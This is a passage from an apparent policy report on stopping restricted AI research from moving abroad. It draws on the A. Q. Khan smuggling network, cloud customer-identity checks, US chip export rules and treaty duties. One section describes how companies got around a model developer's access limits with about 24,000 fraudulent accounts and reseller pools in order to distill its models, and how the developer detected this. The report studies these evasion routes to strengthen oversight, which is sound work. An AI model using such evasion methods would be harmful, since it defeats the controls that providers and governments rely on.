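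Manufacturing leaves the most evidence and is the least common. SCOPE needed a building, imported machine tools, hundreds of tons of metal and about 30 people who could later answer questions, so the police could reconstruct nearly two years of work even though Tinner had removed the drawings.

Transshipment may leave only port and shipping documents, because the goods never formally enter the country. They move from one ship to another or wait in a free trade zone for repacking. Re-exported goods enter the country and then leave, which gives customs officers two chances to inspect them. Khan used Dubai for this kind of transit, and Iranian buyers later used Malaysia in much the same way to obtain goods that American and European suppliers would not have sent directly to Iran.

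Brokers need a company, a bank account and somewhere to meet. North Korea's intelligence service used Malaysian companies to sell military radios under the brand name Glocom. In some cases the company may exist in name only. Salisbury looked up ten Malaysian firms named in leaked US diplomatic cables in connection with Iranian purchasing, and found only seven in the official register.

Each country's records covered only its own stage of the journey. SCOPE's delivery notes ended in Dubai, and a customs officer in Dubai would have seen aluminum parts arriving from an ordinary Malaysian factory. Connecting the parts with Libya required combining several governments' records or knowing someone who already understood the whole route.

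### Why Malaysia

Tahir first planned to have the components made in Turkey with a Turkish partner, according to the Inspector General of Police. The police do not explain why he changed his mind, so any account of his reasons is partly inference.

Dubai was the obvious alternative because Tahir's business was there and the city's customs rules were loose, but as a trading city it probably had fewer machinists who could do precision work. Turkey and South Africa had the engineers, but they also belonged to the suppliers' clubs, so their laws were supposed to stop exports of centrifuge parts. The network still used both countries for other equipment. Blackford thinks South Africa even attracted the network because it was an industrial country with weak enforcement.

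Malaysia had a precision engineering industry and no relevant controls. Tahir had married a Malaysian in 1998 and become a permanent resident there. Salisbury concludes that a country's level of development and the smugglers' connections in it often matter as much as lax regulation.

Justin Hastings, a political scientist, argued in 2012 that the geography of a smuggling network depends mainly on whether its coordinators can use a state's resources. When Khan was buying for Pakistan, the coordinators could use diplomats, who had some immunity, and state aircraft, and their routes were fairly direct. In 1975, for example, a physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium approached a Dutch company for centrifuge electronics. In the Libyan deal, the coordinators had to depend on commercial shipping and on other countries' laws. Hastings argued that this drew them to places where social ties and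 local conditions favored them, and made their routes longer.

Lieggi (2013), in *Technology, not Geography, Drives Current Nuclear Trafficking Decision Making*, replied that Hastings's explanation fits the Khan case but will rarely fit others. In Lieggi's view, smugglers choose routes according to the technology they want and the convenience of global trade. Later Pakistani buyers used commercial brokers in Dubai despite having state backing, and North Korea shipped goods to Myanmar by ordinary freight. Large ports offer speed and near-anonymity, and machine tools are too big for a diplomatic pouch. An article from the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, had similarly blamed the globalization of manufacturing for weakening controls.

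There is evidence for both views. Tahir's marriage came three years before the factory, and it is hard to explain without the marriage why the work went to Shah Alam rather than another industrial suburb in Asia. But Salisbury cites a survey of 122 cases of Iranian purchasing, of which 38 involved China, 13 the United Arab Emirates and only three to five Malaysia. Most of that trade evidently went through very large trading economies. The Libyan deal is also not as clear an example of a network without a state as Hastings's argument needs, because Tahir told the police that some centrifuges and the uranium hexafluoride were flown to Libya directly from Pakistan.

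Hastings and Lieggi both want governments to pay more attention to third countries, but they disagree about what to look for there. If Lieggi is right that convenience determines the choice of country, Larkmoor will rent chips wherever the market is biggest, and parties should concentrate on places like Johor. If Hastings is right that personal ties determine it, parties should look at where Larkmoor's managers have family, former colleagues or old business partners. Lieggi's argument probably fits rented computing power better, because a customer can open an account without knowing anyone, and Hastings's fits a laboratory or a contractor, which Larkmoor would have to trust with a secret.

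### How the network came to light

Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he joined the engineering firm. American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so they could keep watching him. Even so, according to Laufer, Western intelligence services apparently missed his change from buyer to seller in the 1980s and thought he was still supplying only Pakistan.

By 2003 they had informants inside the network. On October 4 a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, sailing from Dubai to Tripoli, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. RUSI cites an account in which American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers to unload, so they were not relying on a customs search to find them. US military trucks took five of the containers to a guarded warehouse. In 2009 Urs Tinner told Swiss television that he had tipped off American intelligence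 about the shipment.

Malaysia's police learned about the factory on November 10 from visiting officers of the CIA and Britain's MI6. South African investigators also acted on information from abroad when they seized eleven containers of centrifuge equipment in September 2004. Blackford thinks the containers might well have left the country unnoticed without that information.

Even with informants, the authorities missed some of the goods. Tahir told the Malaysian police that a Turkish supplier's consignment on the *BBC China* was not seized, and that another Turkish delivery reached Libya soon afterward. In March 2004 Libya reported that a container of P-2 parts from the same ship had also arrived.

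International inspectors were worse placed than the intelligence services. Both Libya and Iran had accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but neither had the Additional Protocol in force. Libya's agreement with the IAEA covered nuclear material in its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere, but not equipment such as aluminum rings. The inspectors also didn't know about all the material, since Libya imported 2,263 metric tons of uranium concentrate between 1978 and 1981 and declared only 1,000, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) lists a series of special reports on Libya that starts on December 22, 2003, after Libya had publicly given up its weapons programs.

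The Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, might have helped. Blackford suggests it could have led them to Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz sooner. But South Africa had the protocol in force and still did not know about a factory on its own territory.

Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, find the poor performance of the whole nonproliferation system the most disturbing part of the affair. Blackford is less severe and argues that if export controls had done nothing, Libya and Iran could have bought from established suppliers, none of which had exported a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant since the 1970s. Instead they paid Khan's prices for goods that were sometimes so bad he had to replace them. Libya barely unpacked much of its equipment, apparently because it lacked the expertise to use it. The controls made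 the program slower and more expensive, which gave the intelligence services time to find it.

### What governments did afterward

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to prevent non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons or the materials for making them, and to maintain effective controls on exports and transshipment. The resolution gave Pakistan, which was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and all the export control arrangements, its first explicit international duty to control nuclear exports, and gave the United Arab Emirates a much clearer duty to examine what passed through its ports.

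The Security Council can bind every UN member under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, while a treaty binds only its parties. In the Larkmoor case, a resolution modeled on 1540 could require state C to forbid restricted AI research even though C had never joined the agreement. If the United States and China led the coalition, they would not veto such a resolution, but the other three members with vetoes, Russia, France and Britain, would also have to refrain from using them.

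C would then have a duty but might do little to fulfill it. Blackford points out that Resolution 1540 does not list the goods it covers or define an adequate control system. Nobody can enforce its standard until something has gone wrong. Some governments also regard the resolution as an imposition, because the Council wrote it without most of them.

The Proliferation Security Initiative is a US-led coalition of countries that cooperate to stop suspicious shipments. President George W. Bush announced it in May 2003, four months before the *BBC China* reached Taranto, although The Dispatch (2021) presents it as a response to the Khan revelations. Blackford credits it with helping to stop the ship, but adds that US officials gave inconsistent accounts of whether the seizure was part of the initiative. The informants may have mattered much more than the initiative. If Larkmoor rented its chips,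 there would be no shipment for the coalition to stop.

Malaysia took six years to pass a comprehensive export control law, the Strategic Trade Act of 2010. Libyan centrifuges posed little threat to Malaysia, and export controls put a lot of its trade at risk. As a leading member of the Non-Aligned Movement, it had also long called the Nuclear Suppliers Group discriminatory. The law passed after Najib Razak became prime minister in 2009 and sought closer relations with the United States. The prospect of American goodwill and trade probably did more than the resolution to get it passed. Blackford cites a study of 20 countries which found that governments adopted export controls more for economic and political reasons than out of a general fear of weapons spreading.

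The Malaysian authorities had no export offense to charge Tahir with, so they detained him without charge as a threat to national security. South Africa could charge two men, partly because its law required a license just to possess such equipment. A law in state C against possessing unregistered AI chips might help in the same way, because prosecutors would not have to prove how the chips had been used.

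Six years would be a long time in AI. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, the compute needed to match a model at the draft's prohibition line would fall below the draft's reporting threshold nearly two years before a state like Malaysia passed its law.

### What carries over to AI research

Manufacturing corresponds to running the experiments. SCOPE took about a year from its agreement with Tahir to its first shipment, because it had to buy machines, obtain metal and train people on the drawings. Larkmoor can start the day it rents a server, and the provider will normally wipe the server afterward for the next customer. Most of the traces that the Malaysian police used would not exist, leaving an account, some payments and whatever logs the provider keeps.

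If Larkmoor built its own data center in C, inspectors would have an easier job than they had with the Khan network. Blackford quotes an expert who thought that any country with a machine tool shop could make some centrifuge components. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so sales of these chips are far easier to track than sales of ordinary aluminum.

Transshipment has almost no counterpart in rented computing, so customs officers have no cargo to inspect. Governments therefore lose a chance both to discover the activity and to seize physical evidence of it. RUSI explains that the seized containers strengthened the position of the United States and Britain in their talks with Libya, because they could confront it with physical proof while protecting some of their sources. A copied log or model file might be harder to use this way, because its owner could call it a forgery and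 showing it might expose the informant who copied it. Seizing one copy of a model also does not stop anyone who has another copy from using it.

Of the Khan network's methods, brokering would carry over best to restricted AI research. Tahir's companies in Dubai stood between SCOPE and Libya, and a reseller of computing time could stand between a cloud provider and Larkmoor just as effectively. The payments would look similar too. SCOPE received about one and a half times as much for its single order as Larkmoor would pay for a month on 1,000 H100s. A bank would see an ordinary company paying a plausible supplier, and the payment for an eight-chip experiment would be too small to attract much attention.

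Skilled people were the network's scarcest resource. Factories in Malaysia and South Africa could make parts, but the designs and the knowledge of how to use them came from Khan and a few associates, some of whom had known him for decades. A foreign AI laboratory would depend on experienced researchers for similar reasons, and they would probably also find one another through former employers and friends. Such people will matter less as AI systems take over more of the research, because anyone who copies the weights of a system that can do research also gets much of the skill that Libya lacked when it received the network's equipment.

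Khan's business also differed from offshoring because Libya was trying to build a plant at home, where inspectors might eventually have found it. Larkmoor would leave the research in C and bring back only the results, so its home state would never have a facility comparable to an enrichment plant for inspectors to find. German weapons research in the Soviet Union is the better precedent in this respect.

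A seller also has to take risks that Larkmoor could avoid. Khan's laboratory advertised, and one of its brochures reportedly showed a mushroom cloud. In 1990 someone apparently offered Iraq a bomb design on Khan's behalf. The Iraqis seem to have refused because they suspected a sting, but they kept a memo about the offer, which inspectors found five years later. When Libya gave up its program, it told the IAEA what it had bought abroad. Larkmoor would have no customers who could expose it in these ways. The nearest AI equivalent of Khan would be a firm in C that sold restricted research to anyone who could pay, and investigators could approach that firm as buyers.

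## Identity checks on cloud customers

The managers of the Malaysian factory that made Khan's centrifuge parts knew that their customer was a trading company in Dubai. No law required them to find out who was behind that company, and they apparently never tried. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would have required them to establish who the customer was, and who was behind it, before and during service. Banks have worked under such rules for decades. American officials and members of Congress have spent several years trying to write similar rules for cloud computing, and their main aim lately has been to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they cannot buy.

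### How the checks work

Suppose Larkmoor sets up a company in state C called Quillmere, and Quillmere asks a cloud provider for 1,000 H100s. Under a thorough KYC rule, the provider would take these steps:

1. Identify the customer. Quillmere hands over its registration papers, address and payment details, and the provider compares them with independent records.
2. Find the beneficial owner. US banks generally have to identify anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a company, plus one person who controls it. On a similar test, Quillmere would have to disclose Larkmoor and the people who run it.
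3. Screen the names against lists of sanctioned people and restricted companies.
4. Watch how much computing power Quillmere uses, and look again at the account if it passes a threshold.
5. Report large or suspicious use to the authorities.
6. Refuse or end the service if the answers are false or the customer is on a list.

A mistake at the second step undermines most of the later ones, because a provider that identifies the wrong owner will screen the wrong person. The last two steps can also conflict, because an abrupt refusal warns Larkmoor, which can then try another provider. US law bars a bank that reports a suspicious transaction from telling the customer, and a cloud provider might need to keep its reports secret too.

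The provider would learn who was renting the chips and roughly how many, but probably little about the experiments. In Larkmoor's case, a name could be enough for state A to start asking questions. If it heard that one of its own companies was renting 1,000 H100s through a foreign company, it could question the managers at headquarters about what the chips were for.

### US rules and bills since 2024

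In January 2024 BIS proposed a know-your-customer rule for American providers of infrastructure as a service. It grew out of an order President Trump signed in January 2021 against foreign hackers, who often rent American servers to hide where an attack comes from. Providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and of any beneficial owner who held at least 25 percent of the customer or had substantial control over it. They would also have had to make their foreign resellers do the same. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report any foreign customer who used the service to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. BIS put off deciding which models would count.

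The rule was still a proposal when Biden left office, and Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back. Even if the rule had taken effect, it would have missed much of the market, because it covered only American providers and, through them, their resellers. A foreign company like Aolani, which buys its own chips, would not have had to comply.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 attached conditions to the chips instead, requiring a license to send advanced chips almost anywhere. The law firm King & Spalding's summary, *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, lists one exception for 18 allies and partners and another for shipments below a per-country limit. Companies could also apply for authorization to build data centers abroad, subject to quotas and strict security standards. According to the legal publisher JD Supra, the final buyer in some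 transactions had to promise not to transfer the chips outside the partner countries, including by renting them out. This came close to treating a rental as a shipment, which BIS had declined to do in 2009.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but it did not formally repeal the rule for another 18 months. This left exporters unsure whether an older license requirement, for chips going to companies with a Chinese parent, still applied, because the rule had moved that requirement into a different section of the regulations. In guidance described by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), BIS confirmed that it did.

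The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) makes approval of some chip licenses for China itself depend partly on the buyer having know-your-customer (KYC) checks that prevent unauthorized remote access to the chips. BIS therefore relies on Chinese buyers to check their own customers, and it probably has few ways to find out how well they do so.

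The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act the same month, by 369 votes to 22. The bill would extend the export control law to foreigners who use a controlled item over a network. It would give BIS clear authority to require providers to check their customers, including at data centers inside the United States, but would not itself require these checks. The House passed an earlier version in 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. The new version is still pending. Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June 2026.

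By August BIS was reviewing how Chinese AI companies legally rent Nvidia chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the review to Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had drawn attention to these rentals. BIS issued its own rule three months later.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on November 16, and it took effect on November 19. It uses "super intelligence" throughout because an executive order has substituted that term for "artificial intelligence". The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting mainly to the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen other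 agencies lead the drafting of a BIS rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), concerns foreign data centers that supply a lot of computing power to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under arms embargoes, which includes China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the restricted data centers as being in the embargoed countries, but the rule applies to data centers "wherever located".

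Anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a license if they know the chips are going to such a data center. BIS decides applications case by case. The duty can also arise after the sale. A data center in Johor might buy chips for Malaysian customers and a year later start renting a large number of them to a Chinese company. Its owner or operator would then need a license, and Morrison Foerster explains that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale.

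Data centers that already had such customers must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". This is milder than an order to stop serving them, and may reflect doubt about whether BIS can forbid a foreign company to continue an existing service rather than just refuse it more chips.

To comply, data centers and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. This is a know-your-customer (KYC) duty imposed through a chip control. According to Stan, American companies must separately file monthly reports to keep their exemption from the new licenses for Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries.

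#### What counts as a lot

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, and the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The table compares this threshold with two others and assumes, as before, that each chip achieves 40 percent of 10¹⁵ operations a second in training.

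| Threshold | Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 draft's limit on undeclared clusters | 16 | About 5 years |
| The November 2026 rule (12 million TPP) | About 760 | About 38 days |
| The Diffusion Rule's level for sending the buyer's promise to BIS before export (253 million TPP) | About 16,000 | Less than 2 days |

(The draft's own estimate for 16 chips is two years, because it assumes faster, lower-precision arithmetic.)

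The rule should reach the deals that worried officials, because even the smallest Chinese rental with a reported chip count, INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips, is well above the November threshold. But a threshold suited to frontier training is much too high for the draft agreement. A customer just below it could use about 8 × 10²³ FLOP in a month, 80 times the amount at which the draft requires a state to report a training run. The threshold also applies to the capacity a customer has at one time, not to the total used in a run, which is what the draft measures. A treaty could limit each customer's chip-hours over several months, which would also cover someone who rented a few chips for a long time.

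#### The authority behind it

Johnson reports that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 both to issue the rule and to skip the usual public comment period beforehand. The public can comment until January 19, 2027. The rule uses BIS's existing power over exports and transfers of chips, so it does not need the broader power over remote access that the House bill would create.

This choice helps BIS abroad because American jurisdiction follows the chip and so extends to providers with no American owner, such as Aolani. Morrison Foerster adds that a covered US chip stays under the rule even inside a foreign-made server, however small its share of the server's value. The choice helps less in the United States, because selling a chip to a data center in Texas is not an export. Chinese companies can presumably still rent that chip unless Congress passes the Remote Access Security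 Act.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. ByteDance runs some of the largest, and recommender systems can use the same kinds of chips as language models. A provider that rents out bare machines has little direct evidence of which kind of system a customer is running, so it may have to rely on what the customer says or look for differences in power use and network traffic.

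### Where the checks fail

If Quillmere buys from a reseller, the cloud provider can correctly identify its own customer, the reseller, and still not know about Quillmere. The 2024 proposal would make American providers responsible for their foreign resellers, and the November rule covers "direct or indirect access". In both cases, the provider depends on the reseller to ask the right questions and pass on the answers. Like any contractor low in a chain, a reseller in C that wants the business has a reason to ask few questions.

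It can also be hard to tell which country a corporate customer belongs to. US officials are investigating Megaspeed, a large buyer of Nvidia chips, on suspicion of diverting some of them to China. Stan calls it a Singapore company, while Johnson calls it Chinese. A provider applying the headquarters test would have to choose, possibly with less information than the investigators have.

Company registers help less than they could. In November 2022 the European Union's Court of Justice struck down a rule that gave the general public access to registers of beneficial owners, because it interfered too much with privacy. The United States began building a register in 2024 but exempted American companies from it in March 2025. Even an accurate register would not list Larkmoor if a friendly local businessman owned Quillmere outright and Larkmoor only had a contract for the results. The provider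 could ask who was really paying for the work, but a dishonest customer could lie about that too.

A customer can also spread its rentals over several providers. Under the November rule, the count covers a single data center or a group of "linked" ones, meaning facilities that share resources and balance work as a unified whole. This prevents one operator from dividing a cluster on paper, but it does not appear to add together 500 H100s at one company and 500 at an unrelated one. A large training run is still difficult to divide between distant sites, and the draft restricts research on ways to do it, but a program of separate small experiments can use any number of providers.

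Providers could catch split rentals only by comparing customer records. The 2001 Patriot Act lets US banks share information with one another about suspected money laundering and protects them from being sued for doing so. Cloud companies could similarly report each customer's beneficial owner and monthly chip-hours to a central office. This would not work if Larkmoor used a different front company for each account, unless those companies shared an address, a director or a bank.

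The 2024 proposal's definition of IaaS leaves another gap. It covered services on which customers can run software the provider has not chosen, including operating systems, and this included some services where the provider maintains the machines. It would not obviously cover a platform where Quillmere uploads data, selects a model and pays the provider to train it. It would be odd to have weaker identity checks on such a platform, since the provider can see more of the work there. A treaty could avoid the problem by basing the duty on the computing power used, whatever the service is called.

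Some research is too small for any threshold to catch. The original transformer experiments, for example, would cost less than $100 to repeat. A provider that investigated the ownership of every customer spending that much would have to investigate nearly everyone. It could instead ask for a verified name and a payment card, which would help investigators later find out who had an account, but the provider would be unlikely to discover the research on its own.

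### Access to hosted AI models

Larkmoor could also pay to use an AI model that runs on its developer's machines. The customer sends questions or tasks over the internet and receives the answers without having the model's weights. This kind of access becomes more important as AI systems take over more of the research, because the customer is then paying more for research work than for computing power.

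BIS's older opinions on the cloud seem to leave such access uncontrolled, because the customer uses the model on the developer's server without downloading it. The Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of some closed models, which would have limited where a developer could send those weights. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule removed that category from the regulations.

In 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two of the company's most capable models. A letter to one developer does not bind its competitors, so an agreement would need a rule that applied to all of them.

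Anthropic does not sell access to its models in China, and in September 2025 it extended this restriction to companies anywhere that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places it does not serve. In February 2026 it reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had got around the restriction with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They had used these accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, to train their own models on the answers. This technique, called distillation, transfers some of one model's abilities to another without copying any weights.

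Identity checks at sign-up missed the copying because it was spread across accounts that averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily produce. Some of the access came through commercial resellers that ran large pools of accounts, one with more than 20,000 at once, and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic closed an account, the reseller replaced it. MiniMax was responsible for about 13 million of the exchanges. Anthropic noticed that campaign while it was still going on, and saw MiniMax switch nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

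Anthropic found the campaigns from the accounts' activity. Many sent similar requests in a coordinated way and shared payment methods and network addresses. A company that rents out chips would have the payments and addresses but not the requests. The developer of a hosted model is therefore much better placed than a cloud provider to notice restricted research, since the customer's instructions and often the code pass through its system. It can also scan all of them automatically. Some business customers negotiate terms that require the developer to delete their data immediately, which would limit later investigation. Others reach the models through a large cloud company that handles their accounts.

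None of this applies to an openly released model. If one is good enough for the work, Larkmoor can run it on rented chips in C, leaving only the company that owns the chips to make a check.

### Tests with false customers

There is little public evidence on how well cloud companies identify their customers. Researchers have run better tests on sellers of companies and sellers of DNA.

*Global Shell Games*, a 2014 book by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, tested whether firms that set up companies for clients follow international standards, which say they should obtain reliable proof of who the real owner is. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to form a company and keep their names out of it. They sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. They randomly varied the emails. Some came from a low-risk country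 such as Norway, others suggested corruption or a link to terrorism, and others mentioned the international rules or offered extra money to avoid them. The researchers did not buy the companies.

In 48 percent of replies, the firm did not ask for adequate identification, and in 22 percent it did not ask for any. Firms in tax havens such as the Cayman Islands followed identification rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding a firm of the rules made it no more likely to follow them, even when the email mentioned penalties. Firms offered more money were considerably less likely to comply. Many firms also seemed indifferent to customers who should have alarmed them.

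The experiment is now more than a decade old, and many countries have tightened their laws since. A firm that replied casually to an email might also have asked for a passport before taking any money. But the 22 percent figure has an uncomfortable implication. A buyer does not need most sellers to be careless, only one. If 22 percent of sellers ask for nothing, and each acts independently, the chance of finding at least one among ten is

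1 − 0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.92

The average provider's identity checks therefore matter less than those of the worst provider the customer can find. State C might have only a few companies with 1,000 H100s to rent, which would reduce Larkmoor's chances of finding a careless one. If Larkmoor needed only a single server, it would have many more companies to choose from.

The DNA test involved sellers who were supposed to check the goods as well as the customer. Companies that make DNA to order usually compare each sequence with those of dangerous viruses and bacteria, and are meant to confirm that the buyer has a legitimate use for it. In the United States this was largely voluntary. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT reported in 2024 that, with the FBI's approval, they had ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies. They disguised the fragments and placed the orders on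 behalf of an organization that did no laboratory work. Thirty-six of the companies shipped them, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to an industry group whose members promise to screen their orders.

The disguise partly explains the result, since software that looks for known sequences can miss altered ones. The companies should also have questioned the customer, because an organization without a laboratory has no obvious need for viral DNA. Most apparently did not ask, or accepted the answer. Each company also saw only its own order, just as a cloud provider sees only its own part of a rental split among several providers.

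A cloud company that can't see its customers' work might fail this kind of test more often than a DNA company, which can read the sequence it is about to make. But renting 1,000 chips involves a contract, engineers and a credit check, whereas a DNA order can go through a website, so the test is probably a better guide to eight-chip rentals than to large ones.

#### Using tests as enforcement

An agreement could regularly use fake customers to test which providers' checks work. GAO, Congress's auditor, has tested the licensing of radioactive materials this way. In 2007 it reported that it had set up a sham company and obtained a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 28 days. The investigators then altered the license to remove its limit on quantity, and suppliers agreed to sell to them. The commission tightened its procedures, partly by requiring visits to new applicants. In another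 test, which GAO reported in 2016, one of three sham companies got a license. Officials turned the other two away, but three attempts are too few to estimate how often the checks fail.

Inspectors could test a cloud provider by posing as a newly formed company with a hidden owner and asking for 1,000 H100s. They would record what information the provider requested, whether it found the owner and whether it reported the order. They could also place several small orders through different front companies to see if anyone connected them. These tests are cheap because the inspectors can cancel before using many chips. A provider cannot prepare for them as easily as for an announced audit, and has to treat every customer as a possible inspector.

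In a party state, the government could authorize the tests. In C, inspectors might break the law by giving false information, and a hostile government could arrest them. Researchers outside government, like Findley and his coauthors, can work by email from another country, though they would find it harder to complete a large order.

### What parties could ask of a provider in a non-party state

The agreement would place no duty on a provider in C, and it would not require C to impose one. The parties would have to work through things they control.

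State A could require every cloud company headquartered there to apply the same checks at its foreign data centers as at home. It could also forbid its own companies to rent computing power from any foreign provider that had not accepted the agreement's KYC standard. This would not stop Larkmoor from using Quillmere, but prosecutors would only need to prove that Larkmoor had used an unapproved provider, not what it had run on the chips. The parties could also make the supply of new chips depend on compliance.

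The closest precedent is a 2010 US tax law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA). The United States wanted to find Americans who hid money abroad, but had no authority over most of the banks that held it. The act required foreign banks to identify their American customers and report their accounts. A bank that refused would lose 30 percent of certain payments from the United States. Some countries' privacy laws prohibited such reports, so the US Treasury negotiated agreements with more than 100 governments. Many of those governments had their banks report to the local tax office, which passed the information to the United States. Most of the world's large banks now comply.

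A computing version could work in much the same way, with a foreign provider agreeing to:

- identify each large customer and its beneficial owner
- require its resellers to do so and give it the answers
- keep records of each customer's chip-hours for several years
- report customers from party states, or owned from them, to the agreement's technical body
- accept test orders and occasional audits

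These checks would not require the provider to read a customer's code, which it would probably refuse to do, but they would be much weaker than inspection. The technical body would learn that a company with owners in A had rented 1,000 H100s, and would then have to ask A to investigate. If A's government was behind the project, the report would still be useful to the other parties, who would otherwise have had to rely on A's own records.

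FATCA also had advantages that an AI agreement might lack. Nearly every large bank needs dollars, so few could realistically refuse to comply. A cloud provider that already has enough chips installed, and has customers outside the party states, might be able to refuse for several years. American account holders were also a small part of most banks' business, whereas a provider in C might have been set up specifically to serve customers like Larkmoor, and would then be asked to report its best customers.

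### Objections to the checks

**Privacy.** A cloud provider that verifies identities has to store passports and ownership records, which are a target for thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor that handled appeals over age checks. Governments could also misuse a register of who rents computing power, for instance to find journalists or dissidents, and competitors could use it to learn that a company was working on a large project.

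Setting a high threshold for identity checks would address much of the privacy concern. Renting an eight-chip server for a month costs about $17,000, which few private individuals would ever pay, so a rule that started at that level would apply mostly to companies and universities. Providers could also have a separate firm verify customers' documents and keep only the result themselves. But any threshold involves a tradeoff, because raising it to protect privacy also exempts more short experiments from the checks.

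If a full check of a company's ownership cost the provider $2,000, that would be about 0.1 percent of the price of Larkmoor's large rental, a negligible amount. But it would be about 12 percent of the price of a month on one server, and more than 50 times the price of repeating the transformer experiments. Small providers would suffer most because they have no compliance department, and some of their customers might move to providers abroad that don't check identities. This risk of losing customers is a serious objection to a rule in one country, but it would be weaker if all the large markets adopted the rule.

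Reading reports also costs money. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year, and investigators can follow up on only a small share. Banks file so many partly because they face penalties for missing a suspicious customer and almost none for reporting an innocent one. If cloud providers had to report every customer above a fixed number of chip-hours, instead of anything suspicious, they would file fewer reports and have less to judge, but customers could more easily avoid being reported by staying just below the threshold.

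Under the November rule, a Malaysian data center may need permission from the US government to serve a Chinese company in Malaysia, even though both are obeying Malaysian law. Malaysia could reasonably object that this infringes its sovereignty. For years it objected to export controls that a group of richer countries had designed without it. A host government can go further and forbid its companies to comply. A 1996 European Union law prohibits European companies from obeying certain American sanctions, and China's 2021 Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official approval.

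Parties could reply that they are setting terms for their own companies and their own chips, and that a provider can refuse. That reply is less convincing when nearly all advanced chips come from companies under the parties' control, because a provider that refuses may have nothing comparable to buy. A more practical answer, modeled on FATCA, is to let C collect the information under its own law. C might also want information about its own companies in return, and many governments that signed FATCA agreements complain that the United States sends back much less than it receives. C would find it easier to accept a technical body that treated every state's data alike than a licensing office in Washington.

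## Legal duties to forbid and report research done abroad

The parties cannot directly oblige a cloud provider in state C to check its customers, but they have much more power over Larkmoor, its staff and its money. Existing treaties contain three kinds of duty that an AI agreement could use:

- a duty not to assist a forbidden activity, wherever it happens
- a duty to punish nationals who take part in it abroad
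- a duty to declare relevant work done abroad to an inspectorate

These duties intrude on C to different degrees. State A can enforce a ban on assistance largely at home, against the manager who signs a contract or the bank that sends the money. A duty to punish someone for work done in C is fully extraterritorial, because A's law governs conduct outside A's territory.

### The duty not to assist

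The best precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Each party promises never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention prohibits. Because the clause covers "anyone", a party may not help a state that has not joined the convention to make chemical weapons. India has made the clause part of its own law, in a schedule called *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*.

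The promise binds governments, but Article VII of the convention also requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the party itself to do, including assisting others.

US nuclear law shows how a government can enforce a ban like this. The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to take part, even indirectly, in producing plutonium or enriched uranium outside the United States without permission. Allen Ho, an American engineer, recruited experts in the United States to help a Chinese state-owned nuclear power company without that permission. He pleaded guilty in January 2017 and received a two-year prison sentence. The help was presumably legal in China, and prosecutors did not need access to a Chinese reactor to prove their case. A similar AI law could make it a crime for Larkmoor to arrange research in C without a permit.

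### The duty to punish nationals abroad

Article VII of the convention also requires each party to apply its criminal law to banned activities by its nationals anywhere in the world. This duty covers only individuals ("natural persons"), whereas the ban at home also covers companies. Under a similar AI clause, Larkmoor's engineer in B would be committing a crime if the engineer was a citizen of A. So would a manager from A who moved to C, but Larkmoor's subsidiary would not.

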